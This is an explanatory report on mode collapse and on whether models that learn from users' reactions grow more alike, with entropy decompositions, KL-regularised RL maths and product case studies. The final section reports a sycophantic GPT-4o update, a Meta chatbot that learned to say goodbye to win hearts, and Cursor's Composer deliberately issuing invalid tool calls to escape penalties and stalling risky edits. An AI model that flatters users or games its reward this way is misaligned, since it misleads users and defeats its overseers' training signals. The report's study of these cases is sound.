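# Does learning in deployment make AI models more diverse or more alike? Mode collapse in populations of models

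## What it means for models to learn in deployment, and what mode collapse is

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every candidate token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently on different days, and another company's model can give a different answer again. Researchers disagree about how much models differ, and about whether the differences grow or shrink once people start to use them. The second question has become pressing because developers increasingly let models' behaviour change with use, through ratings, records of which suggestions people keep, and memories that a single running copy stores about its user.

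The worry behind the research is that if billions of people do creative work with language models that converge on a narrow range of responses, human expression as a whole could become poorer over time. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) notes this concern but disputes the best-known evidence that models do converge.

### From training to release

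Developers build a model in stages. They first adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since either can follow a question on a web page.

Post-training is everything developers do to the weights after this, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, people or another model compare two answers to the same question, and training shifts the model towards the preferred one; direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training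 makes answers with a higher reward more likely. When the score comes from a second model trained to predict human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers often add a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which discourages training from moving the answer probabilities away from those of the starting model.

These stages treat variety differently. Suppose half of all writers end a certain sentence with "river" and half with "road". A base model predicts best if it gives each word a probability of one half. But a reward usually applies to one answer at a time, so if "river" scores slightly higher, a model earns the highest average reward by writing "river" every time. This consistency is often desirable. For example, a model that puts 80% probability on a claim should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" four times out of five. Losing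 variety is a problem only when a question has many good answers.

Base training does not fully reproduce the variety of human text either. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares the outputs of three model families, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with their public training data. It measures variety by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the text still varies once the prompt is known. The outputs consistently varied less than the training text, across model sizes, text lengths and ways of sampling. Pythia and GPT-Neo are base models, so at least some of the narrowing happens before any training on human preferences.

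### Four routes from use to behaviour

Most models stop learning before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Conversations with users don't change the weights, which stay fixed until the company releases another version.

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues write the probabilities of a system's outputs as p(· | z, x), where x is the input and z is the system's internal state, which can include earlier messages, stored memories and the weights. In a frozen system, z keeps its starting value, so every user faces the same distribution of answers to a given x, regardless of the date or what anyone has said to the system before. If z can change, the distribution can differ between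 users and over time.

Deployment-driven learning means any change in the behaviour of a model, or of an instance, that comes from its use by real users. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation, instructions and stored memory. Pacchiardi and colleagues define continual learning more narrowly, leaving out the new versions that a provider releases from time to time. This report includes those versions because user feedback can shape them.

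The slowest route is to train the next version of a model on user feedback. Users rate answers, correct them, ask again or give up, and a developer can turn these reactions into example answers, preference pairs or a reward for the next training run. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or Google might do this between versions, but it does not document any company's practice and complains that outsiders know little about the updates.

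A developer can also retrain a model so often that training and use nearly merge. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the coding company Cursor can ship new weights for its Composer model as often as every five hours, based on users' reactions. Other firms sell tools for similar retraining. According to Inc. Russia, customers of Trajectory, an 18-person start-up, choose an open-source model and connect the company's platform to their live applications. The platform then automatically retrains the model on data about how well it performed. Two customers, Harvey and Rogo, use it to teach their systems the fine points of contract analysis and business valuation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged in January 2026 that this kind of learning was not yet happening at scale in the largest general-purpose models.

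An instance of a model can change while its weights stay the same. Within a conversation, everything the user and the system have written so far is part of the input to the next answer. Between conversations, many products store information outside the model and read it later, such as notes about the user, searchable documents, or files in which an agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) records skills for reuse. Two people who start with the same model can therefore have noticeably different assistants a month later, even though the weights are identical. These changes are easier to undo than changes to the weights, because someone can delete a stored document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a single learned pattern from a model's weights.

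The remaining route runs outside the product. People publish text that models wrote for them, and developers collect text from the web to train their next base model, so the output of this year's models becomes part of next year's training data. Some developers also train one model on another's outputs deliberately, which is called distillation. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) mentions contamination from synthetic data as one possible reason why different companies' models resemble each other.

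How a route affects variety depends mostly on how many people share the change it brings. A new version changes the model for everybody at once, while a stored memory usually changes it for one person. Frequent weight updates can be shared or separate. Cursor updates a model that its customers share, though it is also exploring versions for particular organisations, while Trajectory's customers each train their own. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that storage and weight changes can both happen separately for different users or centrally in a single model. Model-written text on the web has the widest reach, because it can carry the habits of one company's model into another's.

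A system that learns in deployment also partly produces the experience it learns from. A user's next message depends partly on what the system has just written, and an agent may determine its own next input by choosing which tool to call. An early quirk can therefore generate data that later reinforces it.

### Where the term "mode collapse" comes from

The term "mode collapse" was first used in image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two competing neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator tries to tell those images from real ones. In statistics, a mode is a peak in a distribution, meaning a kind of thing that turns up often. A collection of dog photographs might have a mode for each breed. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that mode collapse gets its name because the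 real data have many modes and the generator's output covers only a few of them.

Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) defines mode collapse as a problem in which a generator learns to map several different random inputs to the same output. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare in practice but partial collapse is common. In partial collapse, a generator might produce many images with the same colours and textures, or many images of the same dog from different angles.

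*Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* also contains a proof that explains the pull toward mode collapse. If the discriminator is fixed, the generator's best policy is to turn every random input into whichever image the discriminator rates most likely to be real. In ordinary GAN training, the discriminator also changes. It learns to reject that image, the generator switches to another, and the two can cycle through the modes without the generator ever covering them all at once. A language model trained against a fixed reward is in the same position as a generator with a fixed discriminator, and the KL penalty is one of the few things that keep it from collapsing.

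*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post that a researcher using the name janus wrote for the AI safety company Conjecture, applied the term to language models. When asked "are bugs real?", OpenAI's instruction-following model text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied, in nearly the same words, that there was no one answer. It did so even at temperature 1, the setting at which the program samples directly from the model's own probabilities, and it often gave a single next token more than 99% probability. OpenAI's older base model davinci gave varied answers to the same question. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely, whereas text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Rewording the request changed which number was most likely, and that number's probability ranged from about 10% to 70%.

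janus tried raising the temperature of such a model, but this did not restore the variety. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before it departed from the stock answer. Editing the middle of an answer did not help much either, since the model would follow the new words for a clause or two and then often end with the same closing sentence. janus called such an ending an attractor.

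The post's observations held up better than its explanation. It originally blamed RLHF, in both its title and text, but janus later added a correction saying that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, according to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply that also came out of Conjecture. The reply repeated the random-number test on text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF, and the preference for 97 disappeared. Across four prompts, the base model was not consistently the more varied one. The reply suggested that this was because of the KL penalty, which limits how far RLHF can narrow a model's probabilities and which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks. Readers also pointed out that davinci was the wrong base model for the comparison, since text-davinci-002 descended from code-davinci-002.

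This did not settle the matter, and the most useful objection was about measurement. Someone who had written a lot of poetry with both models found text-davinci-003 far narrower, despite the random-number results, and suspected that the test looked at too small a scale. Their example was an OpenAI model that had been trained too hard to maximize a score for positive sentiment, after which its stories ended in wedding parties. Such a model may still have plenty of choice at each token, because there are many ways to word a story that ends in a wedding, even though the plots are alike. Since a model can be collapsed in its ideas but varied in its wording, it matters which of the two a study measured.

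Current usage is looser than the GAN definition. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net, applies the term to the loss of variety that follows RLHF or instruction training, including the recognisable "ChatGPTese" of assistants' prose. This definition includes a cause, which is part of what researchers dispute. It is better to define mode collapse neutrally, as the concentration of outputs on a few answers where many are equally acceptable.

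Even under this definition, mode collapse covers two findings that need separate evidence. Within-model repetition means one model gives nearly the same answer each time someone asks it the same question. Between-model homogeneity means different models give nearly the same answers. Either can occur without the other. Jiang and colleagues make the same distinction, using the terms intra-model repetition and inter-model homogeneity.

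Model collapse, despite its similar name, is a different problem from mode collapse. It is the loss of rare content when models learn from the output of earlier models, as in experiments that repeat this step over several generations. Model collapse is thus a change in content over a chain of training, whereas mode collapse describes how a model's answers are spread at one moment. Writers sometimes use one term for both. *You are not immune to mode collapse* does this for image generators stuck on a typical house and for the damage that people expected from AI-written training data. According to the essay, such training turned out to work well for developers who know what they are doing. The two problems are connected because a model that has lost rare content has fewer answers to choose from, but a model can show severe mode collapse without being trained on any machine-written text.

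### Measuring variety in a population of models

A model population is the set of models, or of instances, that people use at a given time. Its variety has an exact definition, which begins with entropy. Take one question and let p(a) be the probability of each possible answer a. The entropy of the answers, in bits, is

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Entropy in bits is 0 when one answer is certain, 1 when two answers are equally likely, and 2 when four are. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, so a model with 2 bits of entropy is as varied as one that chooses evenly among four answers.

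Now take several models. Model i has its own answer probabilities pᵢ and a weight wᵢ, its share of the population, with all the weights adding up to 1. Pool the answers, so that each answer's probability in the pool is the weighted average of its probabilities in the models. Then

H(pool) = Σ wᵢ H(pᵢ) + D

The sum is the average entropy within models, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, a documentation page for the information-theory software package dit, defines D as the entropy of the mixture minus the weighted average of the separate entropies, so the equation is exact. D is also the average number of bits that an answer reveals about which model wrote it. It is 0 when all the models have the same answer probabilities, and at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of models.

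The documentation gives an example with two sources. One produces red or blue with equal probability, and the other does the same with blue and green. Each has an entropy of 1 bit. The pooled outputs are a quarter red, half blue and a quarter green, with an entropy of 1.5 bits, so D is 0.5. A red or green output identifies its source, while a blue one is equally likely to have come from either.

Four models with four possible answers and equal weights show the extremes, along with two cases nearer to real life.

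| How the four models answer | Pool (bits) | Within models (bits) | Between models (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each always gives its own answer | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each spreads evenly over all four answers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All always give the same answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each gives its own favourite 70% of the time and each other answer 10% | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| All give the same favourite 70% of the time and each other answer 10% | 1.36 | 1.36 | 0 |

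When each of the four models always gives its own distinct answer, every model has an entropy of 0, but the pool contains all four answers in equal parts. Someone who uses only one model sees only one answer and may assume that AI in general gives that answer, while someone who consults all four models sees every answer. When each model gives all four answers equally often, the pool is just as diverse, but a user can get the full range by asking one model repeatedly, and using more models adds no new answers. When all four models always give the same answer, neither asking again nor switching models produces a different one.

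The first two cases call for different remedies, but the pooled figure alone is not enough to distinguish them. Measurements on single models, in turn, don't show whether the models differ from one another. In the last two rows of the table, every model has the same 1.36 bits, so a test of any one of them would give the same result, even though the models have different favourites in one population and share one in the other.

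A similar split appears in real data. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for 50 metaphors each about time and measured the spread of the answers with Rao's quadratic entropy, which is the average dissimilarity of two answers drawn at random. They computed dissimilarity from embeddings, the vectors of numbers a model uses to represent a text's meaning. The spread was 0.144 within models and 0.301 across all the answers pooled. The difference, about half of the pooled spread, lay between models, even though time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

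The pool's diversity depends on how heavily each model is weighted by use, which usually gets too little attention. Suppose again that each of four models always gives its own answer, but that one of them handles 97% of all use and the others 1% each. The pool's entropy then falls from 2 bits to about 0.24 because the market has become more concentrated, even though no model has changed. An average over models can therefore differ greatly from an average over what people read.

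The formula works for instances as well as models. Copies of a frozen model that have no memories and have the same instructions have a divergence of 0 by construction. As the copies accumulate different memories, their divergence can rise, even while models from different companies become more alike.

Three cautions apply to any figure of this kind. Nonsense can raise entropy just as invention can, so entropy is informative only among acceptable answers. Entropy also depends on which answers are counted as the same. If "time is an ocean" and "time is a tide" both count as versions of "time is a river", entropy drops, and Schaeffer and colleagues concede that there is no independent standard for how fine the categories should be. Finally, a raw similarity score needs to be compared with a null, the level of similarity expected if the effect in question were absent, because answers to the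 same question share a topic and vocabulary anyway.

### Three views of what deployment does

One view is that learning from use makes models more alike. People reward much the same things whichever company's product they use, and training makes rewarded answers more likely, so each model's range of answers narrows and the models converge on similar answers. In the equation, both the variety within models and the divergence between them fall.

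However, no two systems have the same experience. Companies have different customers, and instances of one model get different users, tasks and tool outputs. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude from this that instances follow diverging trajectories. If this effect is the stronger one, divergence should increase with use. Each model or instance could still become more repetitive in its own way, as in the population where every model has one answer and no two share it.

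Others argue that models already differ little when they are released, because developers train them on overlapping web text, use similar post-training methods and sometimes train on each other's outputs. On this view, learning from use makes models only modestly more or less alike.

Common origins and common rewards would both make today's models resemble one another, so measuring their similarity at a single point in time cannot show which explanation is right. To decide between them, we need to know how much models differ before users influence them, and whether that difference then grows or shrinks with use.

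## The argument that rewarding what users like makes models alike

The argument for convergence starts from the overlap in people's tastes. A developer who trains a model on users' reactions, as OpenAI did for a 2025 update of GPT-4o, usually fits one reward to all users, which averages their preferences. Reinforcement learning then concentrates the model's answers on those that score highest. If several laboratories do this with similar rewards, their models should end up giving similar answers, even if they started out different.

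The argument's weak point is how similar the laboratories' rewards have to be. The mathematics of the training step shows that two models can diverge even when their rewards are almost identical.

### How much tastes overlap

People who compare answers agree more often than chance. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies in which trained labellers disagreed with one another, or with researchers, on 23% and 37% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if everyone chose at random. Agreement is weaker on open-ended questions. When Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each pair of answers to such questions, the votes were often split. Tastes therefore seem to overlap least on the questions where mode collapse matters most.

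Raters who disagree about content may still all prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it is a major cause of mode collapse. They base the idea on psychology research that found people come to like things they have encountered before and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters everywhere have this bias, it pushes the rewards of different laboratories in the same direction.

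To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues needed to separate familiarity from accuracy. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer's correctness and its overall helpfulness separately. *Verbalized Sampling* takes 6,874 pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt and have the same correctness rating. It measures how typical an answer is by the average log-probability per token that a base model assigns to it, and it models the reward as

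r(a) = r_true(a) + α ln p_base(a)

plus noise. Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and a positive α means that raters reward typical text over and above that. The estimate of α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B served as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When one answer was more typical than the other by one standard deviation, the odds that raters found it more helpful were 42% to 47% higher. In other words, it would win about 59% of the time instead of 50%. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, α was 0.46 and 0.49.

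The effect is moderate, and some of it may reflect real differences in quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and a well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful. Zhang and colleagues ran a second test on samples of 2,500 pairs of answers from each of four datasets. Five base models gave the higher probability to the answer that raters preferred in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. This test did not hold correctness constant, and only two of the datasets consist entirely of human judgements. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in another, UltraFeedback, so a laboratory that trains on it adopts the preferences of a competitor's model.

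Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out, even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer would include their preference for conventional answers. The paper also finds that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. A fine-tuned model's output can be more or less varied than the target text, depending on the model and the data.

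### One score for people who disagree

A reward model gives each answer to a prompt a single number. In the usual method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

A gap of 0 between the scores predicts an even split, and a gap of 0.85 predicts a 70 to 30 split. Because one set of scores has to fit everyone's comparisons, the method treats disagreement as random error around a common opinion. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) describes this as standard practice and calls the evidence for personalised rewards mixed.

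Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in setting the scores, the method's averaging amounts to ranking answers by their Borda score, which is named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves the same result when there is what it calls hidden context, which includes any differences between raters that the data do not record.

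Suppose 100 people compare three film suggestions. Forty-five of them rank horror first, then comedy, then the musical. Forty rank the musical first, then comedy, then horror. The other 15 rank comedy first, then horror, then the musical. Comedy beats horror by 55 to 45 and the musical by 60 to 40, so its Borda score is 0.575, compared with 0.525 for horror and 0.40 for the musical. The fitted reward for comedy is about 0.14 higher than for horror and 0.47 higher than for the musical, although only 15 people rank comedy first.

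Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others dislike. Critics of the rule have long complained that this benefits bland options. Many developers average even more crudely. Before fitting the reward, they reduce the votes on each pair of answers to a majority verdict, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one.

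*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward cannot align a model with groups whose preferences differ, and illustrates this with a model that follows the majority group and ignores the minority. With only two answers, though, the split in preferences can still be worked out from the gap between their fitted rewards, which is 0.85 if people split 70 to 30. The model stops reflecting the minority's preference when it is then trained to pursue the higher reward, even if people split 51 to 49, as in an example from Xiao and colleagues.

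### How training turns scores into answers

The KL penalty softens this outcome. Let p₀(a) be the starting model's probability of giving answer a, p(a) the trained model's probability, r(a) the reward, and β the weight of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

J(p) = Σ p(a) r(a) − β Σ p(a) ln[p(a) / p₀(a)]

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence of the trained model from the starting one. To find the best p, define a new distribution

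p\*(a) = p₀(a) exp(r(a) / β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(a) and substituting the result into J makes p₀ cancel, which leaves

J(p) = β ln Z − β Σ p(a) ln[p(a) / p\*(a)]

The first term does not depend on p. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of p from p\*, which is never negative and is 0 only when p equals p\*. The best possible model therefore answers according to p\*, so each answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / β).

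If a model starts with two answers equally likely and people prefer one of them by 51 to 49, the formula gives the preferred answer a probability of 51% at β = 1. That rises to 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. At β = 0.02, a model that starts with the three film genres equally likely suggests comedy 99.9% of the time, so 85 people out of 100 almost never get their first choice.

The starting model's bias also matters. Xiao and colleagues imagine people who prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30, and a trained model that outputs "apples" 90% of the time. At β = 1, this happens if the starting model already outputs "apples" 79% of the time.

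Two laboratories might each have a model that answers a question with A, B or C. Laboratory 1's model starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and laboratory 2's with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. One measure of how much the models differ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 for identical models and 1 for models that never give the same answer. Here it starts at 0.30.

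| Answers with reward 1 (others 0) | β | Laboratory 1: A, B, C | Laboratory 2: A, B, C | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50%, 30%, 20% | 20%, 30%, 50% | 0.30 |
| B | 1 | 33%, 54%, 13% | 13%, 54%, 33% | 0.20 |
| B | 0.2 | 1%, 98%, under 1% | under 1%, 98%, 1% | 0.007 |
| A and C | 1 | 62%, 14%, 25% | 25%, 14%, 62% | 0.37 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 71%, under 1%, 28% | 28%, under 1%, 71% | 0.43 |

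The argument for convergence holds when both laboratories reward B. At β = 0.2, the laboratories end up with nearly identical models, even though neither model preferred B at the start and the laboratories didn't copy each other or share data.

Repeated updates strengthen the effect. If a company starts each version from the previous one, applies the penalty relative to that version and rewards the same answer again, the exponents add up. This means n updates with a penalty of β have the same effect as one update with a penalty of β/n. For example, five updates at β = 1 raise B from 30% to 98%, as does one update at β = 0.2. A company that retrains every few hours, as Cursor can, could compound the effect many times in a week unless it ties the penalty to an older model or changes the reward.

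### How strong the pull is in practice

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what the optimum looks like at the settings developers use. They divide the formula for one answer by the formula for another, which removes Z:

p\*(a) / p\*(b) = [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β)

The ratio of two answers' probabilities thus grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as common. At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as likely.

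*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that common settings often specify a target with a single peak, so even a laboratory with unlimited computing power and a perfect training method would get a collapsed model. This happens when rewards vary and the penalty for departing from the starting model is weak, or, at any penalty strength, when good answers earn equal rewards but the starting model strongly favours one of them. The paper's conference version makes a slightly looser claim, that probability concentrates on a single high-reward region, which could contain many similar answers.

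*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse to the usual training objective's use of the reverse KL divergence, which tends to settle on one peak of a distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this tendency appears when a model is too simple to represent several peaks. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks under either the reverse or the forward KL, but the usual target has only one peak.

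*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. This result follows from the same formula and only seems to conflict with the argument above. An answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ meets the condition, but no user will ever see it.

Real training may not reach the optimum. The formula also applies only when developers use the penalty, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that some reinforcement learning on checkable tasks omits it. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore ran experiments, including one in which they trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. They repeated the training with several penalty strengths, and all but one of the ordinary runs produced a model that always gave the same number,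 usually 1, which the base model had favoured.

According to the formula, equally rewarded answers keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the base model, so unless the base model's preference was already extreme, training narrowed these models more than the optimum required. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that this happens because the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution exactly. When β is small, training then moves towards distributions the network can represent, which concentrate on fewer and fewer valid answers.

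In another experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a learned reward model, using two standard reinforcement learning methods. An embedding-based measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.41 to about 0.50. The average number of distinct kinds of answer fell only slightly, from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other. Both experiments measured repetition within one model, so neither shows directly that different companies' models converge.

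### When rewards leave models different

The argument doesn't hold in the last two rows of the table, where both laboratories reward A and C equally and don't reward B. As β falls, B disappears, but laboratory 1's model still produces A five times for every two times it produces C, and laboratory 2's model does the reverse. The distance between the two models rises from 0.30 to 0.43.

By the measures of the previous section, each model's entropy falls from 1.49 bits to 0.86 as β approaches 0, while the divergence between the models rises from 0.10 bits to 0.14. The same training makes each model more repetitive but the two models less alike, because it removes only the differences that affect the reward.

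Exact ties are common when a program checks answers, because every correct solution typically gets a reward of 1. Reward models trained on human preferences produce finer scores, so ties are rare and a slight shared preference can be enough to make models converge. Suppose A earns 1 and C earns 0.9 at both laboratories. Laboratory 2 starts out giving C more often than A, but it gives A more often when β is below about 0.11. At β = 0.02 both laboratories give A at least 98% of the time, and the distance between them is 0.01.

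However, a slight disagreement between the laboratories' rewards can have just as large an effect. Suppose laboratory 1 scores A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0.95, while laboratory 2 scores them at 0.95, 0 and 1. The scores have a correlation of 0.996, and most people would call them the same reward. Yet at β = 0.01, laboratory 1's model gives A 99.7% of the time and laboratory 2's gives C 99.7% of the time, so the distance between them is 0.99. When the penalty is weak, the models converge only if the laboratories agree on the best answer, not just broadly on which answers are good and bad.

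The rewards that different laboratories learn may not always agree. A Borda score depends on which alternatives raters saw, and Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of others. Laboratories that collect ratings on their own models' outputs show raters different sets of alternatives, so they could learn different rewards even from identical users. Companies that compete for customers may also want their products to differ.

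Typicality bias is the best reason to expect agreement, but its effect depends on whether the laboratories share an idea of what is typical. *Verbalized Sampling* puts its model of the reward into the formula for the optimum and obtains

p\*(a) ∝ p₀(a)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(a) / β)

Here the starting model's probabilities serve as the measure of typicality. Among equally useful answers, training raises these probabilities to a power greater than 1, which favours the answers that model already preferred. If α equals β, the power is 2. When A, B and C are equally useful, this power increases the distance between the two laboratories' models from 0.30 to 0.55, because laboratory 1's model moves towards A and laboratory 2's towards C.

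The two laboratories' models converge only if the same answers are typical for both. The HelpSteer results make this plausible, since base models from two companies both predicted the same raters' preferences, with similar estimates of α. (Those estimates use average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so they don't directly give the size of the power.) But if this is how models converge, preference training mostly amplifies a resemblance the base models already had.

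### Whether a reward could pay for variety

All these results assume that an answer earns the same reward however often the model gives it. Mode collapse results from defining the reward this way, and developers could define it differently. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and a KL penalty can counteract that pressure but not remove it. The paper proposes dividing each answer's reward by the probability that the model gives it, so that common answers earn less. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good answers that the starting model rarely gives, so that the optimal model is equally likely to give any answer above a quality threshold.

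Users' reactions don't reward variety across responses, though. A user who asks for a metaphor about time judges only the one on the screen. The thousandth person to read that time is a river may like it as much as the first, so their approval doesn't show that 999 others have already read it. A developer who wants variety has to add a reward for it, and learning from use alone keeps pushing models toward the same answers.

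A reward for variety also works within each model, and it can make different companies' models more alike. If both laboratories' models come to give A half the time and C half the time, the distance between them falls to 0.

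## What training on users' reactions has done to real products

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have each described what happened when they trained a product on its users' reactions. In all three cases, the model moved towards whatever the company counted as success. Each account covers only one company's system over time, and none measures whether different companies' models became more alike. They are therefore only indirect evidence about convergence, showing which behaviours users' reactions favour and whether different products drift the same way.

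### Approval and a warmer tone

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals it already used in reinforcement learning. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

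OpenAI believes that several changes combined to cause this. The update also altered how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Together they weakened the company's primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no figures for the separate changes, so we can't tell from this case how much the thumbs reward contributed.

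The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests and in an A/B test, in which a company gives the new version to some users and compares their behaviour with that of everyone else. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem, since thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were among its measures and training had just rewarded the model for getting favourable clicks. Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

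Meta ran a more controlled experiment with a similar reward. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to an answer they like. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to predict which answers would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They made three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on the heart reward, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

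| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 answers | Answers containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100 | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | about 110 | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | about 128 | 2.8% | −16% |

The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. People leave a heart on about one answer in a thousand, so the 28% rise in hearts amounts to only 28 more per 100,000 answers. Training on these rare reactions changed the chatbot's tone for everyone who used that version.

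A longer project at Meta produced a model with a similar tone. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was to increase engagement, measured by how regularly and how much people used the characters. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 raised both measures in week-long A/B tests. Over the whole series, the share of answers with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%.

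This project relied less on users' reactions than the other two did. The main reward came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two answers. Nie and colleagues found signals from users noisy even after heavy filtering. They tried five and settled on two, the predicted chances that a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. These helped them select example answers for fine-tuning.

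The shared drift towards warmth and agreement is the best evidence from these products that user approval moves different companies' models in the same direction. But this drift is in manner, and models can share a cheerful tone and still differ widely in content. The effect also depends on what people use a product for. In Han and colleagues' experiment, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, so a company whose customers mainly write software would probably see less of it.

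### Shortcuts and corrections

Training can also raise a reward in ways the company did not intend. In Han and colleagues' data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart, because people tend to leave hearts when a conversation ends. After training, the chatbot began ending conversations early. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye on every turn, for instance when a user typed gibberish. This is a small case of mode collapse, because one stock ending displaced others, though it affected fewer than 3% of answers.

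Cursor's models show how shortcuts arise in a faster loop. Jackson and colleagues describe the five-hour cycle behind the coding model Composer in a post that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026. Cursor records how programmers respond to the model's work and turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then calculates new weights, runs the updated model through coding tests, and releases it if nothing important has got worse. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error for these figures.

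Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. The model reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls in a fixed format, and Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and code it didn't write carried no penalty. The rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

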